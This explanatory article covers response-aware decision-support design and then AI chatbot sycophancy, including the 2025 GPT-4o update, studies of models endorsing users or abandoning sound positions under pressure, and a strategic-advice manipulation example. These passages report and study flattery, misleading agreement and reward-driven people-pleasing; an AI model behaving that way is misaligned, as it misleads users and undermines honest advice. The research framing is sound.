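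The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring type E, while the "complementary" algorithm recommended against it. They gave the same advice on the other types. Two more versions gave no recommendation for types B and C.

| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, with no advice on B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
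| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, with no advice on B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The complementary algorithm led to the best decisions, even though its recommendations were correct in only 72% of cases, compared with 76% for the predictive algorithm. Participants also overrode the complementary algorithm more often. A buyer who compared the two on accuracy or adherence would therefore have chosen the predictive algorithm.

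The experiment tested the approach under favorable conditions. The researchers built the applicant pool so that the participant and the algorithm each had useful information that the other lacked. They also knew exactly what the participants knew, whereas a company that designs a hiring tool doesn't know what its managers notice in interviews.

### Learning where people go wrong

A designer without that knowledge can start from records of decisions that people made alone. McLaughlin and Spiess's method looks for groups of cases where people made many mistakes and recommends the opposite of what they usually did. Whether this helps depends on when people follow advice.

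Participants who had no algorithm made about 43 right hires, 24 wrong hires, 17 wrong rejections and 16 right rejections out of every 100 decisions about type-E applicants. If people followed every recommendation, "hire" would be the better advice, because it would correct 17 mistakes and create 16, while "don't hire" would correct 24 and create 43. If people followed advice only when their own choice was wrong, "don't hire" would be better, correcting 24 mistakes instead of 17. On these figures, "don't hire" becomes the better advice once people are about four times as likely to follow a recommendation that corrects them as one that misleads them.

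The designer can learn that ratio by giving users different recommendations at random and comparing the results, but not from records of unaided decisions, in which nobody received advice. Randomly varying the advice can therefore add information about users, even though randomly varying the forecasts in Philadelphia added no information about crime.

McLaughlin and Spiess tried this with their own data. For each personality type, they picked the recommendation from whichever group had decided best on that type. The result was the predictive algorithm with no advice on types B and C, which had scored 78.8%. If people responded to the advice on each type independently, this combination should have done at least as well as the complementary algorithm, apart from chance. It did almost three percentage points worse. This suggests that people react to a tool's whole pattern of advice, so changing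 one recommendation may also change how they respond to the others.

### Advice that users follow only some of the time

Many decisions come in sequences, and a user may follow the first piece of advice but not the second. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe such a user with a single number, θ, the chance of following the tool at each step. The rest of the time, the user keeps to habit:

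actual behavior = θ × recommended behavior + (1 − θ) × habit

Suppose a doctor usually prescribes a standard drug, and 70 of 100 patients recover. With a new drug, 80 would recover if the doctor adjusted the dose after a week, but only 40 if the doctor left the dose alone, as is usual with the standard drug. An ordinary tool recommends prescribing the new drug and adjusting the dose, because that is the best plan.

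Now suppose the doctor follows each recommendation half of the time. Of 100 patients, 50 stay on the standard drug and 35 of them recover. Another 25 get the new drug with the adjusted dose, and 20 recover. The last 25 get the new drug without the adjustment, and 10 recover. The total is 65, five fewer than with no tool at all. In general, the number of recoveries is

70 − 30θ + 40θ²

| Chance of following each recommendation | Recoveries per 100 patients |
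|---|---|
| 0% | 70 |
| 25% | 65 |
| 50% | 65 |
| 75% | 70 |
| 90% | 75.4 |
| 100% | 80 |

A doctor who follows less than 75% of the advice does better with a tool that recommends the standard drug, even though the doctor would have prescribed it anyway. So a confirming recommendation can be the best one. The new drug is worth recommending only if the doctor will adjust the dose at least 75% of the time, no matter how often the doctor accepts the first recommendation. The hospital could solve this problem by including the dose change in the original prescription.

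Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any θ between 0 and 1, the plan that would be best under full adherence can do worse than the user's habit by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, even a user who follows 90% of the advice does worse than with no advice. A tool that takes θ into account avoids this, because it can always recommend the habit. Its advice remains optimal even if the user's lapses come at the worst possible moments, as long as the user still follows at least a share θ of the advice at every step.

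The model does not account for why users depart from the advice, so it treats a doctor who spots an error the same as one who forgets. θ is also harder to measure than it seems, because an override log includes cases where the advice matched what the doctor would have done anyway.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite work by Sun and colleagues in a warehouse at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where packing staff often ignored the software's choice of box. Sun's team predicted which orders workers were likely to pack differently and changed the recommended box for those orders. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The fall in packing time is the better evidence that the change helped.

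### Showing advice only where it helps

A designer can also leave the advice unchanged and choose when to show it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break their release terms before trial. Each participant judged 50 defendants, giving an estimate before seeing any advice. A program then determined whether to show an algorithm's risk score. It had been trained on 6,250 earlier estimates to identify when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

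| When participants saw the risk score | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

The program showed the risk score for 37% of defendants, and its choice to show or withhold was right 74% of the time. Its advantage over constant advice was statistically significant but small. The last row shows how much could be gained from better timing, but no real program could match it because it requires knowing what each defendant went on to do.

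Participants who saw the risk score on every case adopted it only 31% of the time when it differed from their own estimate. Those who used the selective program adopted it 74% of the time. Among participants who saw the score at random, those who saw it less often followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. But showing the score at random led to worse estimates than showing it on every case, so making advice scarce is not enough to improve decisions.

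Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm. Participants without advice put the risk at zero for about one defendant in ten, and these were more accurate than their other estimates. The algorithm never predicted zero, and participants who always saw its scores almost never did either, whereas those with selective advice still did.

Selective advice also changed the mix of errors. If a risk above 30% counts as high, participants with the selective program wrongly labeled 23% of the defendants who kept to their release terms as high-risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42%. A court might not accept more missed violations in exchange for fewer false alarms, even though the average score improved.

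Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate the effect of the advice more directly. They define its value for a case x as

value(x) = error rate without the advice − error rate with it

If there is a limit on how often the tool can give advice, the best policy is to give it where this value is highest, and never where it is negative. The cases with the highest value may not be the hardest ones, because people may misuse advice on a hard case or get no benefit from it. To estimate the value, researchers need some people to judge each case with the advice and others without it.

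When people classified emails as honest or fraudulent, constant advice lowered their accuracy to about 76%, from 79% without advice. In a simulation based on these records, selective advice raised accuracy to about 81%. Live studies with 545 participants then compared the selective policy with letting people choose when to ask for help. On blurry photographs, accuracy was 80% with the policy and 77% when people chose for themselves. On emails, it was 82% and 83%, which is no real difference.

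The email participants agreed with 96% of the advice they requested but only 85% of the unrequested advice. If they had accepted all the unrequested advice, their accuracy would have been 85%. People may resent unrequested advice, but those who ask for help are also likely to be unsure, so they would follow advice more often anyway.

Other methods account for whether the user will accept the advice. The program in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) gives a recommendation only if a model of the user estimates the chance of acceptance at 50% or more, and it is penalized for disagreeing with the user. This avoids pointless arguments but may also withhold a correct warning from the person most likely to dismiss it. The method in *When not to help* (2025) withholds advice in familiar situations so that the user will still be attentive in difficult ones. In a simulation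 with no human users, this produced 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for none. Those figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about how attention fades.

### A tip that seemed wrong at first

If a useful recommendation is surprising, the designer can also give users time to test it. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) studied this in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, using a computer game about running a kitchen. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and try to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible.

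The researchers recorded people playing without help and used reinforcement learning, a method that improves a strategy by trial and error, to find out how good each move was. A program then compared many short tips. For each one, it replaced the recorded moves that the tip would have changed and added up the expected improvement. This favors tips that correct serious mistakes over tips that replace a move with one that is barely better.

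In the harder version of the game, players had two rounds with a full staff, then four without the chef. The program's tip was "Server should cook twice". The server cooks slowly, and players had just learned not to give the server cooking tasks. But if the sous-chef does all the cooking, the other burgers have to wait.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,011 new players to this tip or to one of three other conditions. Some got no tip for the last four rounds. Others got the tip that earlier players had most often recommended, "Server should cook once". The last group got a tip that copied frequent moves in the best strategy, regardless of how much those moves mattered.

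Most players ignored the program's tip at first, and one said it "seemed counter intuitive". Adherence more than doubled over the four rounds. By the last round, 19% of the players given this tip had found the best possible strategy, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players given the tip finished in 37.1 steps on average, and the minimum was 34. Players without a tip took four rounds to reach the level that players with the program's tip reached in the first. Players given the tip based on frequent moves were slower than players with no tip.

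More players followed the human tip, and more of them liked it. But players with no tip followed the same plan about as often, so the tip mostly confirmed what people would have done anyway. The tip was also wrong, because the best strategy has the server cook twice.

The program valued each move as if the player would play perfectly afterwards, a weakness in its tip that the drug example helps to explain. Players did not play perfectly, and one complained of doing worse after trying the tip. But players, unlike the doctor, could start again, and they had four rounds to adjust the rest of their strategy. Those who got the tip also found useful moves it did not mention, such as having the server chop once.

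Players could see their own results after every round, so they could find out that a surprising tip was right.

### What designers need to know, and what users may notice

The methods need different information about users, and each could stop working as intended if users change their behavior.

| Method | What the designer needs to know | Where to get it | What may change once users notice |
|---|---|---|---|
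| McLaughlin and Spiess | What users decide alone and when they follow advice | Unaided decisions with known results, then randomly varied advice | Users may react differently to the same recommendation |
| Grand-Clément and Pauphilet | Users' habits and how often they depart from them on advice | Records from before and after the tool's introduction | Adherence may rise or fall, which changes the best advice |
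| Noti and Chen | When a user's first answer is likely to be worse than the tool's | First answers recorded before any advice | Users may put less effort into first answers |
| Giacchetta and colleagues | Error rates with and without the advice | Different people judging the same cases | Users may resist advice they did not request |
| Bastani and colleagues | Which of users' habits cost the most | Recorded work and a good strategy to compare it with | Users may learn the lesson, so the tip becomes obvious |

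All these methods also require information about which decisions turned out well. Noti and Chen used only defendants whom courts had released, because nobody knows what the detained ones would have done if released. Child welfare agencies have the same problem with reports they never investigate.

Users who notice that advice is selective can also learn from not receiving any. Suppose a user is right on 80 of 100 two-option questions. The tool recommends the other answer on 14 of the 20 questions the user gets wrong and, by mistake, on 8 of the 80 the user gets right. When a recommendation appears, it is right 14 times out of 22, or 64%, so a user who knows how the tool works should switch. When nothing appears, the user is right on 72 of 78 questions, or 92%, and can reasonably feel more confident.

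But suppose the designer then hides half of the 14 useful recommendations because the user would probably reject them. Now 85 questions come without advice, and the user gets only 72 of them (85%) right. A user who still believes the old rule will be too confident on those questions and can't tell which answers the tool would have disputed.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tests how users respond to advice they know is selective. In this 2026 experiment, 455 participants made eight financial decisions. The researchers told one group that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial, and the other that it would always advise. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and it always differed from the participant's first choice.

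Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, acceptance was 53.3% with selective advice and 38.2% with constant advice. Among the rest, it was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that confident users find it tiring to weigh every recommendation against their own judgment. Greater acceptance did not always lead to better answers, though, because each question had two good answers and some participants switched from one to the other.

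The AI in fact withheld advice at random. Confident users therefore became more receptive because of the description and the occasional gaps in advice, not because the AI was good at choosing when to advise. A company could get the same increase in adherence from a tool that selects its advice badly.

### Manipulation and disclosure

Choosing advice for its effect can look like manipulation. The complementary algorithm in the hiring experiment recommends against type-E applicants even though 60% of them are good. A manager who mistook that recommendation for the algorithm's best estimate might reject a good engineer because of it. Withholding advice can also mislead a user who assumes the tool found nothing to report.

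The same methods work for someone whose goals differ from the user's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who wants the user to reach a particular decision and expects the user to combine the advice with another, predictable source. For example, a seller who wants a customer to settle on a price of $50, and expects the customer to average the seller's figure with a chatbot's estimate of $40, can say $60. The calculation resembles the one for the doctor who follows only half the advice. But the doctor's tool is designed to help the patient recover, which the doctor also wants, whereas the seller wants the customer to pay more.

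Defenders of response-aware design can reply that someone always chooses what a system displays. PredPol showed 20 boxes out of thousands, hospitals choose the threshold for a sepsis alert, and Allegheny's tool displays only the highest rank of any child in a report. Reporting the most accurate prediction also affects decisions, and the doctor's case shows that the effect can be harmful. No display is neutral, but that does not justify every way of choosing what to display.

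Changing when advice appears is easier to defend than changing what it says. Noti and Chen kept the program that estimates risk separate from the program that decides when to show the estimate, partly to prevent misuse. A single program doing both jobs could learn to exaggerate risks because exaggeration pushes people toward the desired decision. With separate programs, users may see an estimate less often, but it is still the algorithm's best one.

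A fair test of the method is whether it would still work if users understood it. The hiring experiment does well on this test. Participants could see which personality types got which recommendation and were reminded that the algorithm had no information about the job. The benefits were larger among those who correctly answered questions about their algorithm, although these participants may also have been more careful in general. About 39% of those with an algorithm got at least one question wrong, so publishing the rule does not ensure that people understand it. The Dutch police analysts would do worse on this test because they replaced the forecasts without telling their managers.

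At a minimum, disclosure would tell users what result the tool is designed to improve, when it withholds advice, and whether a recommendation can differ from its best estimate. Often the tool could avoid the conflict by giving the reason. For type E, it could report that most of these applicants are good but most of those outside engineering are not. This is accurate and gives the manager a reason to hire the engineers and look harder at the others.

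Users also need a way to see withheld advice. This would weaken the selection somewhat, because some people would look every time. But participants in Giacchetta and colleagues' study were good at deciding when to ask for advice about emails, and they usually followed the advice they requested. An agency should keep the withheld recommendations and check them against later results, separately for different groups of people, because a policy can improve average results and still lead users to miss more dangerous cases. If the agency withholds some advice at random to learn how users react, it should say so and not present these as cases where advice would not have helped.

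## Chatbots that agree with their users too readily

To choose advice by its effect, a designer must first estimate what the user would decide alone. People who ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice usually reveal this themselves. Someone who asks "Am I right to skip my cousin's wedding?" hints at the answer they hope for. A chatbot can fit each answer to the person asking, unlike PredPol, which marked the same boxes whether or not an officer expected them.

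Chatbots often agree with what their users suggest. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot is likely to say yes both to someone who asks whether films are getting longer and to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. At least one of those users comes away with a false belief.

### How training rewards agreement

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human feedback. People rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more like the highly rated ones. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

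Suppose users are wrong in 20 of 100 conversations, and they approve of 90% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of those that correct them. A chatbot that always agrees gets 90 approvals. One that is always accurate gets 84, with 72 from users who are right and 12 from users who are wrong. Training on approval alone would therefore favor the chatbot that always agrees, even though it is right only 80% of the time.

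A developer can prevent this by rewarding accuracy as well. If accuracy has a weight of c and approval has a weight of 1 − c, the accurate chatbot's lead is

lead = c × (100 − 80) + (1 − c) × (84 − 90) = 26c − 6

The accurate chatbot scores higher as long as accuracy counts for more than about 23% of the score. Suppose the weight starts at 30% and the developer makes three changes that each lower it by three percentage points. Each change would be harmless on its own, but together they lower the weight to 21%, and training starts to favor the chatbot that always agrees.

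Ratings may not be the only cause. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a request to test an idea as a request to support it, or may continue the conversation in the direction the user set. Several of these causes could operate at once, and researchers have not yet separated them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

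OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This resembles the three small changes in the example, although OpenAI described its assessment as early and published no weights or measurements.

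OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it mostly measured whether people liked the answers, which the new reward had trained the model to achieve. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

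The company then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a launch over such problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help when bad advice has visible consequences, but a user who never finds out that the advice was bad can stay satisfied for years.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

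In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. On average, the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did.

The researchers used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In one of the Reddit posts, quoted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

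On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. That could mean about 58%, if the increase is relative, or 87%, if it is in percentage points. The overall figure of 49% is probably an average of gaps in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated.

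The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases. Choosing sides at random would have given about the same rate, so this result alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgment. The requests for advice are better evidence because the models' answers can be compared with human answers to the same questions.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict that Reddit readers had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower the average score, on a scale from 1 to 7, was with endorsing replies than with critical ones.

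| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the source of those replies more. They also said they were more likely to return to it, and some described it as objective. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence.

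The experiments had no neutral condition, so the differences may come from the criticism as much as from the endorsement. In the live chats, nobody independently established who had been at fault. Some participants may have behaved well, and the critical chatbot would have misled them.

### Compliments and one-sided facts

Steve Rathje and colleagues studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that the first experiment assigned participants to discuss gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to agree with them, or one told to challenge them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

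Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the third experiment, which separated validation from facts, one-sided facts caused most of the change in people's views, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer could therefore remove the validation that users notice and still leave most of the effect on their opinions.

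These political questions have no agreed answers, so the experiments cannot show whether people's views became less accurate. Batista and Griffiths used a puzzle with a correct answer. They showed 557 participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants gave a guess and said how sure they were, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them new examples.

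| How the chatbot picked examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to pick | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Participants became slightly more confident, and few found the rule.

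A simplified version of the researchers' argument shows why. Suppose a user thinks a narrow rule and a broad rule are equally likely. The narrow rule allows 10 possible examples, and the broad one allows those 10 and 90 others. If someone draws an example at random from the true rule and it fits the narrow one, the odds of the narrow rule rise by a factor of

(1/10) / (1/100) = 10

If a user assumes that a chatbot picks its examples at random, one example that fits the user's guess raises the guess's probability from 50% to 91%, and a second raises it to 99%. But if the chatbot picks examples because they fit the guess, it will produce a fitting example whichever rule is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability should stay at 50%. The user will become almost certain without having learned anything, even if they reason perfectly from their assumption and have no confirmation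 bias.

### A sycophantic chatbot that changed people's minds

A larger experiment found that a chatbot can flatter users and still move them away from their first choice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, from a pool of 30 that included investing money, estimating taxes and sharing a bonus with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they talked to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot.

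Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected it to push people further in the direction they already favored. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

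Suppose a user has thought of four reasons to invest and none against. A chatbot lists five reasons to invest, including those four, and three against. About 62% of its answer is supportive, but the new information is one reason for investing and three against. A chatbot that mostly agrees with a user can therefore still give mostly surprising information, as long as it raises points the user has not considered. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise think the useful content of the advice outweighed the flattery.

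Conlon and Schwardmann's result does not contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding about personal conflicts. When a user gives a one-sided account of a quarrel, the chatbot has no other source for the other person's view, whereas in an investment decision it can draw on general knowledge. The comparisons also differed. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot.

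This difference may also explain why the two teams reached different conclusions about what users like. Participants in the first set of experiments preferred endorsement to criticism, but those in the second found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may want some validation, but not as much as possible. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

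### Why automatic disagreement fails too

An obvious remedy is to have the chatbot challenge its users. Whether this helps depends on when it objects. By Bayes' rule, an objection should change the odds that the user is right as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(objection if user is right) / P(objection if user is wrong)

A chatbot that always objects does so whether the user is right or wrong, so its objection doesn't change the odds that the user is right. The table shows what a user who is right 80% of the time would learn from each of four chatbots.

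| Chatbot | Chance that the user is right after an objection | Chance that the user is right after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | – | 80% |
| Always objects | 80% | – |
| Objects half of the time, at random | 80% | 80% |
| Objects to 50% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones | 29% | 88% |

Only the last chatbot gives the user information, both when it agrees and when it objects. A user who notices that a chatbot always objects has good reason to ignore it, even when the user is wrong.

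The reasons given with an objection can still be useful. In the number puzzle, examples picked to contradict the guess helped somewhat because they were true. If the user guesses "numbers that go up by two", the example 2, 8, 14 proves the guess wrong but still fits "even numbers in increasing order". A random example such as 18, 4, 10 would rule out both guesses, which may be why random examples helped more than contradictory ones.

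### Devil's advocates in group decisions

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view so that the others examine it. People are often unconvincing in this role because they do not believe their own arguments, and they may worry about how the group will treat them. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 as the devil's advocate.

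Groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction alone, saw a recommendation from a separate AI model and discussed the case before giving a final answer. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of the recommendation model's training data. The model was 66% accurate overall but only 48% accurate for those defendants. The devil's advocate argued against either the model's recommendation or the group's majority. It either asked questions only at the start of the discussion or took part throughout.

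An advocate that argued against the recommendation throughout the discussion helped groups judge better when to rely on it. An advocate that argued against the majority had no significant effect. Groups improved mainly on the kinds of defendants the recommendation model had seen in training, where it was more reliable. That fits the calculation above, because the advocate objected to every recommendation, so the group could not learn from its objections where the model was weak. Its arguments may still have made people look more closely at each case.

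Groups with this advocate made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A company that relied on user satisfaction would probably have removed the most useful version. OpenAI similarly released a worse version because users liked it.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, by Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), describes a chatbot that objected only when there was a reason to. In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining these facts. After each message, one model scored how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member or raise an objection. The score for an objection rose when members agreed quickly without considering alternatives. The chatbot stepped in if the highest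 score was above 70 out of 100.

Without the chatbot, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose correctly. With it, 26 of 46 (57%) did, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The chatbot did not know which candidate was best, so it could not have steered groups toward the answer. When it wrote to the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one person had known, compared with 1.7 without it.

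The experiment cannot show how much the objections contributed, because the same chatbot also wrote summaries and encouraged quiet members. A group also counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with the chatbot were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may come from persuading one remaining dissenter.

Objections can also help people who already disagree but are reluctant to speak. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said of having a chatbot as devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought it was easier to decide without the AI if the outcome would be the same anyway. The researchers hypothesize that a moderate amount of challenge improves decisions but too much exhausts the group.

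### Written rules for disagreeing with users

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a specific rule against sycophancy. The model may acknowledge why a user holds a view, but it should not change its position on a factual question just to agree. If users ask for criticism of their work, it should offer criticism and not only praise.

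Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, discourages excessive agreement as part of a broader duty of honesty. Claude may choose its words kindly but should not mislead people or stay vague to avoid an argument. If a plan looks mistaken, Claude should say so and then respect the user's decision.

The two documents prescribe much the same behavior when a user is mistaken. Under both, the model may adapt its tone to the person but may not change the facts, and neither requires it to look for something to dispute. The Model Spec's rule is easier to test, since a tester can ask the same factual question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers. But a written rule has little effect if nobody checks whether the model follows it. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and that the company's evaluations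 had not been broad or deep enough to catch it.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Recent models still give in to users who keep pressing them. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. Another AI model played the user, who might repeat a request, mention personal experience or push back. A different model judged whether the replies were sycophantic and, separately, whether they ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings and circumstances.

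With ordinary instructions, the models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position under pressure without new evidence. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test with only one question would miss nearly all of them.

These rates are probably higher than those in everyday use. The researchers made two versions of each scenario, and when only one caused the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to fail, they kept that one. The results are more useful for comparing models and instructions than for estimating how often a typical user gets sycophantic advice.

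Pulipaka and colleagues then told the models to prioritize accuracy. They also asked four of the models for both accuracy and warmth, and the table shows failure rates for two of these. "Cold" replies are those that failed to acknowledge the user's situation, which was tested in 110 separate scenarios.

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
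| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy instructions reduced sycophancy in all eight models but also made them all colder, five significantly. For example, a model might correctly tell a frustrated manager that a missed deadline does not prove bad intent, without acknowledging the frustration. Asking for warmth as well prevented most of this coldness but left more sycophancy. The researchers had written those instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

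Coldness is a different fault from needless disagreement. The accuracy instructions do not seem to have made the models stubborn, at least when the evidence was clear. One scoring rule required a model to change its position when the user provided good evidence, and no model broke this rule under either the ordinary or the accuracy instructions.

It is less certain that they avoided making the models object to users who were right from the start, because most of the scenarios involve a user pressing for an answer that the evidence does not support. A developer could check by testing a model with equal numbers of correct and mistaken users and counting its objections to each group. Those counts would give the two probabilities in the Bayes formula, and so show how much an objection from that model should change a user's mind.
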